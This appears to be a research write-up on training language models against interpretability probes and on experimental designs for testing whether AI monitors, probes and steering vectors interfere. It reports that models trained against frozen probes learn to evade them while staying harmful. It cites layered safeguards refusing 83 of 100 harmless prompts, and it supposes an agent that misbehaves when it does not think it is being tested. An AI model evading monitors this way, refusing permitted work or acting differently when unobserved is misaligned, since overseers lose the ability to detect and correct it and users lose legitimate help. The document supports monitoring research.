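Several experiments have shown that training a model on a monitor's readings can teach it to evade the monitor. With a linear probe, for example, the score falls if training moves the activations in the direction opposite to the probe's weight vector, even if the bad behaviour the developer wanted to remove stays the same.

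*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether updating the probe prevents this. The researchers tried to reduce harmful answers in a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction had been projected out, and in Mistral 7B, which had no training in refusal. They also tried to make Qwen3-14B more honest. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe scored the activation at every token, and training reduced the average of

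max(0, 1 + s)

where s is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful or dishonest. The loss is zero once a score reaches −1 or less. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original.

They compared three ways of handling the probe:

- A frozen probe stays the same throughout.
- An updated probe continues to learn from labelled examples after every change to the model.
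- A retrained probe starts again from scratch after every change.

With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, and their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probes and retraining them each reduced the score substantially, with little loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The researchers traced the failure to a shift of all the activations. In a simplified example, harmless answers score −2 on average and harmful ones 2. If training lowers every score by 4, the averages become −6 and −2. The loss on harmful answers falls from 3 to 0, although they still score 4 points above harmless ones. A probe that updates during training can move its boundary to −4, which raises the loss on harmful answers back to 3. Shifting all the activations then no longer lowers the loss, so the model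 has to write answers whose activations are closer to those of harmless text. The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training as they adjusted to changes in the model.

Honesty also improved on 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict what it had said it believed. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several linear probes per layer. The researchers picked the best saved version of each model using the same 100 prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat smaller on new prompts.

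#### Whether the property stays readable

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The table gives their AUROC for training with a single linear probe.

| Probe used in training | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| Updated | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |

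Training barely changed the AUROC figures, which fell by at most 0.04 with 16 non-linear probes. The property was just as readable after training with frozen probes as after training with updated ones, even though the models trained with frozen probes still behaved badly. Evidence of better behaviour therefore has to come from the models' answers.

The test for dishonesty is also easier than the problem a developer faces, because its examples and the data for fitting the probe both came from models instructed to deceive. On the pressure prompts, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, a new probe was not very reliable even before training, with an AUROC of 0.73. Training lowered this only slightly, to 0.72.

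The safer models also behaved in ways a developer would not want. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful prompts. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled, particularly from Mistral. Training on the probe's score can steer the model away from harmful activations, but the score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. By contrast, Qwen3-14B's answers remained coherent after the honesty training.

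The training also changed the effect of projecting out the refusal direction. This raised ordinary Llama 3 8B's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07. Those models seldom refused even before the intervention, so they did not depend on that direction to avoid harmful answers. An auditor who projects out refusal to uncover hidden harmful behaviour would get very different results from the two kinds of model.

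The study contrasts its results with the view, which it attributes to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on interpretability tools. The results are a counterexample, but a limited one, because the runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps and the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger training. Even in these runs, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers when the probe was retrained. Another weakness is that an updated probe keeps learning from the same labelled examples, so if they leave out some kind of harm, training does nothing to discourage it.

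Developers can also use probes in training to make information easier to read. Dingeto added small linear predictors to a model during training and rewarded the model when they could read chosen content from its activations. On a model with 160 million parameters, new probes then detected 64 chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the added training. The method initially failed with 512 words. Most of the words were absent from most texts, so the predictors could score well by always predicting "absent", and the content became no easier to read. Their training loss looked good, and only a separate probe not used in training revealed the failure. Giving the rare cases more weight fixed the problem and raised the AUROC of new probes to between 0.97 and 0.99.

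## How to test whether a set of monitors can run together

Refitting a probe after a model update restores its accuracy, but a team also needs to know whether the tools it runs at the same time affect one another. Most of the methods for testing this already exist. Statisticians use factorial experiments to measure combined effects, and equivalence tests to show that a difference is small. Companies that run online experiments compare identical set-ups to measure noise, and programmers replay recorded runs. This section proposes applying these methods together to steering vectors, probes and text monitors. No published study appears to have done all of this.

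### Two tools, four set-ups

A team can measure the interaction between any two tools in the same way as for a prompt combined with steering, by running the same prompts with neither tool, each alone and both. If the first digit shows whether the first tool is on (1) or off (0), and the second digit does the same for the second tool, the interaction is

(Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀)

This is the second tool's effect when the first is on, minus its effect when the first is off.

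Suppose the first tool steers an agent so that it does not act as if it is being tested, and the second blocks a command whenever a probe's score reaches a threshold. The table shows how often the agent misbehaves.

| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 10% | 6% |
| Steering on | 14% | 15% |

The interaction is (15 − 14) − (6 − 10) = 5 percentage points. The safeguard prevents some misbehaviour in the unsteered model but none in the steered one. If the two effects added up, the rate with both tools would be 10%. One possible cause is that steering lowers the probe's scores, so the safeguard rarely blocks anything.

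The team needs an outcome it can measure the same way in all four set-ups, such as a judge's verdict on what the agent did. If the order of the tools matters, as it does for some edits to a model's weights, the team has to test both orders.

*SameFact* (2026) used this design on language-model agents. It combined two ways of presenting a decision with two sets of available actions, and calculated the interaction with the same formula. The two-by-two design can miss an interaction that appears only at an untested steering strength, or only when a third tool is running.

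### How many runs a test needs

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For an interaction between four rates near 10%, with 1,000 independent runs in each set-up, it is

√(4 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The test will therefore reliably find only interactions of about 5 points or more. Finding one of 2 points takes about 7,100 runs per set-up, or 28,000 in total.

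Interactions are harder to measure than the average effect of a single tool. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows that the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many runs. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. When it did, the estimate would average more than three times the true size.

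The interaction is easier to detect when one tool completely disables the other. It is then twice the disabled tool's average effect, and detecting either one takes the same number of runs. The two-by-two design is therefore much better at finding a tool that has stopped working than one that works slightly less well.

Checking whether a tool has a significant effect in one condition but not in the other is a common shortcut, but it can suggest an interaction that the data don't support. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists it among the reasons so many studies seem to find interactions. Suppose a safeguard reduces misbehaviour by 3 percentage points without steering and by 2 points with it. With 1,000 runs per set-up, the first effect is significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.9, so there is no real evidence of an interaction.

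Small samples also weaken some of the existing evidence. Duzan and Stickland's test of a steering vector with guidance prompts had about 20 to 30 changed decisions in each set-up. The estimated interaction was 31 points with a standard error of about 15, so it is only about two standard errors from zero.

Using the same prompts in every set-up reduces the noise, because differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. Repeating each prompt and averaging the answers reduces it further. In an example with 164 coding problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this cut the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

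Ten answers to one prompt are not ten independent observations. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested models with six paraphrases of each question. To estimate the uncertainty, Kaplan repeatedly drew random samples of whole questions, keeping the paraphrases of each one together. A team testing monitors can resample prompts in the same way, keeping all the answers to each prompt together.

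### Testing ten tools

Ten tools form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, including the one with no tools. Running each combination 1,000 times would take about a million runs. Testing only the pairs takes 56,000 runs. Each two-by-two test compares both tools together, each tool alone, and neither, so the 45 tests can share the ten single-tool set-ups and the one with no tools.

Testing 45 pairs also produces false alarms. If no tools interact, about two pairs will still look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all the pairs, not just the ones a user might want to report. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 45, which raises the smallest interaction the test can reliably find from 5.3 to 7.8 points.

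A fractional design needs far fewer runs. It tests a balanced selection of combinations, so every run contributes to the estimate for every tool and pair. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small language model with 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Each change is coded +1 when on and −1 when off, and the 16 combinations are those whose five codes multiply to +1.

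Statisticians have long used such designs. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that tested six changes to the feedback given to hospital staff and managers, using 32 of the 64 possible combinations.

For ten tools, a standard design uses 128 on/off combinations. With 32 runs of each, or 4,096 in total, it estimates all 45 interactions between pairs of tools with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points if the rates stay near 10%. Testing the pairs separately would take 56,000 runs in total to reach the same precision. The design's estimates differ slightly in meaning because each one averages over settings in which the other eight tools are on or off.

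#### What a fractional design cannot detect

A fractional design needs fewer runs, but it can't separate some effects. In Sengupta's selection, the five codes always multiply to +1, so the product of any two codes equals the product of the other three. The estimate for a pair therefore also includes any joint effect of the other three changes. If the pair contributes +5 points and the other three contribute −5, the estimate is zero. Repeating the same combinations doesn't separate the two effects. Connor and Young (1961) state in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* that their designs assume joint effects of three or more factors are negligible.

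Testing a smaller selection of combinations can make it impossible to tell one pair's interaction from another's. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of an agent with eight of the 16 possible combinations. This design separates each component's own effect from the pair interactions, but it can't separate each pair's interaction from that of another pair, so it would be a poor choice for a team that wants to know which two monitors interfere.

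Because monitors use thresholds, a set of tools can easily fail together even when every pair in it works. Suppose a harmful case scores 2 above a probe's threshold, and each of three steering vectors lowers the score by 0.7. With any two vectors on, the case still scores 0.6 above the threshold, so tests with one or two vectors would find no missed alarm. With all three on, it scores 0.1 below the threshold and the probe misses it. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) checks larger combinations of defences by splitting them into pairs, so it could miss a failure like this.

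A team should therefore also test the full set of tools it plans to use. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did this with seven safeguards on the open model Vicuna-7B. The safeguards included two probes, a classifier, a system prompt that encourages refusal and a method that combines the model's answers to slightly altered copies of a request. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately on 100 harmless prompts, at least one safeguard caused a refusal on 60 of them. With all seven running, the system refused 83, including 23 for which no safeguard had caused a refusal on its own.

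Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the system prompt and the altered copies, which change what the model writes instead of just blocking requests. The other safeguards then read a changed model. Their study is the closest published test to the one proposed here, but it compares individual tools with the complete set. Finding out which tools caused the extra refusals would require testing smaller combinations.

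### Comparing identical set-ups

Before comparing different set-ups, a team should compare identical ones. Online companies call this an A/A test, and the textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* has a chapter on it. For a two-by-two test, the team can run four set-ups that differ only in their labels and calculate the interaction, which should be zero apart from noise.

A team needs to run many such comparisons. Spotify likens a single A/A test to one coin flip and recommends running dozens. In 20 comparisons, about one should be significant at the 5% level by chance. Five or more significant results would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so they would suggest that the runs vary more than the team's formula assumes.

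Noise depends heavily on the task. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same model with the same instructions. Up to 9.8% of answers to school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse between runs, compared with less than 2% on short classification tasks. Judges also add noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same text to a model judge twice, its verdict on whether the answer was harmful changed in 4.7% of cases.

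A noise check also needs to cover the server conditions of the real test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in batches of different sizes, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the same answer as the prompt run alone, but a batch of eight gave a different answer, starting at token 58. A team that checked only the larger batches would have missed the difference.

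The team should mix the four set-ups in random order and record which model answered each request. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. If the team ran the set-ups one after another, a switch like this could look like an interaction.

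Missing runs are another warning sign. If one combination of monitors makes long sessions crash, for example, its remaining sessions are no longer comparable with those in the other set-ups. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* advises that, in a large experiment meant to have equal groups, a ratio of group sizes below 0.99 or above 1.01 probably indicates a serious problem.

An A/A test, which compares identical set-ups, does not reveal errors that affect them all equally. A judge that counts garbled text as compliance will do so in every set-up, so the test will still show a difference of zero.

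### Replaying the same text

For monitors that only read, a team can save transcripts and run each monitor on the same text, both alone and alongside the others. If a monitor's verdicts differ between the two runs by more than rounding or a model judge's randomness can explain, the likely cause is a software fault, such as one monitor's verdict leaking into another's prompt.

Replay also shows how often two monitors miss the same cases. Yang gave 1,119 fixed agent actions to a rule-based filter and four model judges. Of the 560 actions that a monitor should have stopped, the filter missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Their misses overlapped on 1.3% of the 560 actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But for two judges that each missed 10.5%, the overlap was 5.2%, almost five times the expected 1.1%.

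Testing monitors separately would not have revealed this. Yang also added rules to the filter that reduced its own misses by 20%, but those rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

A team can also use replay to study steering, by passing the same transcript through the model with steering on and off. Suppose a probe's average score on that text is 0.5 without steering and −0.5 with it, and the average in live steered sessions, where the model writes different text, is 0.1. Steering then lowers the score by 1 on fixed text, and the change in text raises it by 0.6. The drop on fixed text may reflect a real change inside the model, so the team also has to compare the scores with the model's behavior.

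Replay misses anything that depends on a live response, such as what an agent does after a safeguard blocks a command. A single transcript may also lack the evidence a monitor needs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether language models could detect sycophancy when the transcripts looked the same whether or not the answer depended on the user's opinion. Their accuracy was 49.6% with one transcript, no better than guessing. It averaged 83.9% when they also had a second transcript, in which the user held the opposite opinion, and a rule for comparing the two.

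### Error rates with the other tools on

The team should measure each monitor's true- and false-positive rates at its usual threshold, both with the other tools off and with them on. This requires cases labelled as harmful or harmless. The labels must describe what the model did in the set-up being tested, because a label from an unsteered session may be wrong once steering has changed the answer.

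Small changes in a low false-positive rate take many cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing an increase from 1% to 2%, a team needs about 2,300 harmless cases in each set-up.

Other conditions can also change these rates. In Yang's experiments, a judge recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and on 76 in another, where the prompts and the way the software delivered the cases were different. A team has to keep such details constant, or it may blame another monitor for the difference. The measured rates also apply only to cases like those in the test, so the check can miss failures on new kinds of traffic.

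### Using several control vectors

If a steering vector changes a monitor's error rates, the cause may be the concept it represents or just steering itself. To find out, the team can repeat the test with several random vectors and several control vectors for unrelated concepts, all of the same length as the original. It needs both kinds because vectors about bookshelves changed GLM-5's behaviour about as much as the vectors under test did.

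Each control adds two set-ups, one with the monitor and one without, so ten controls at 1,000 runs per set-up add 20,000 runs. The team can then compare the interaction for the real vector to the interaction for each of the ten controls.

This check misses some interference if the team looks only for effects larger than those of the controls. If steering with any vector makes a probe unreliable, the real vector will look no worse than the control vectors. The two-by-two test and the error rates show whether interference is a problem in practice, and the controls help to explain it.

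### Showing that tools are compatible

An equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*, checks whether the interaction between tools is smaller than a margin the researcher chose in advance. The margin is needed because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. In the test's usual form, the tools pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the interaction lies within the margin. A test that merely finds no significant interaction does not show that the tools are compatible, because it may have had too few runs to detect one.

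Suppose a team measures an interaction of 1 point with a standard error of 1.9. The 90% interval runs from −2.1 to 4.1, so the tools pass with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2. With this standard error, the tools would fail at 2 points even if the measured interaction were zero, because the interval would run from −3.1 to 3.1.

The table shows what a two-by-two test can achieve with rates near 10%. The last column assumes that the true interaction is zero.

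| Runs per set-up | Standard error | Interaction found 80% of the time | Margin passed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90 points | 5.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 4,000 | 0.95 points | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 16,000 | 0.47 points | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |

The margin should depend on how much interference the team can tolerate. If a monitor has a 1% false-positive rate on a million harmless cases a day and reviewers can handle 12,000 false alarms a day, the rate can rise by at most 0.2 percentage points. Published claims rarely include such a limit. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none included a margin set in advance.

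A margin can also be too loose. Yang tested whether the filter's errors were independent of each judge's errors. All four filter-judge pairs failed the stricter of two margins and passed the looser one. But a pair of judges whose errors were clearly linked also passed the looser margin, so Yang did not accept passing it as evidence of independence.

Teams testing monitors can include a similar check by creating interference of a known size. For example, steering the model along a probe's direction shifts that probe's score by a predictable amount. If the tools still pass, the margin is too wide or the test is faulty.

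An equivalence test of averages can miss changes in individual cases. Singh compared five pairs of compressed model versions on 1,000 mathematics questions. On average, the two versions in a pair differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of questions were answered correctly by only the first version and 8.5% by only the second. A monitor could likewise catch 80 of 100 harmful cases both with and without another tool, but miss a different 20 each time. The team should therefore report how many individual verdicts changed and check whether the newly missed cases are more serious than those missed before.
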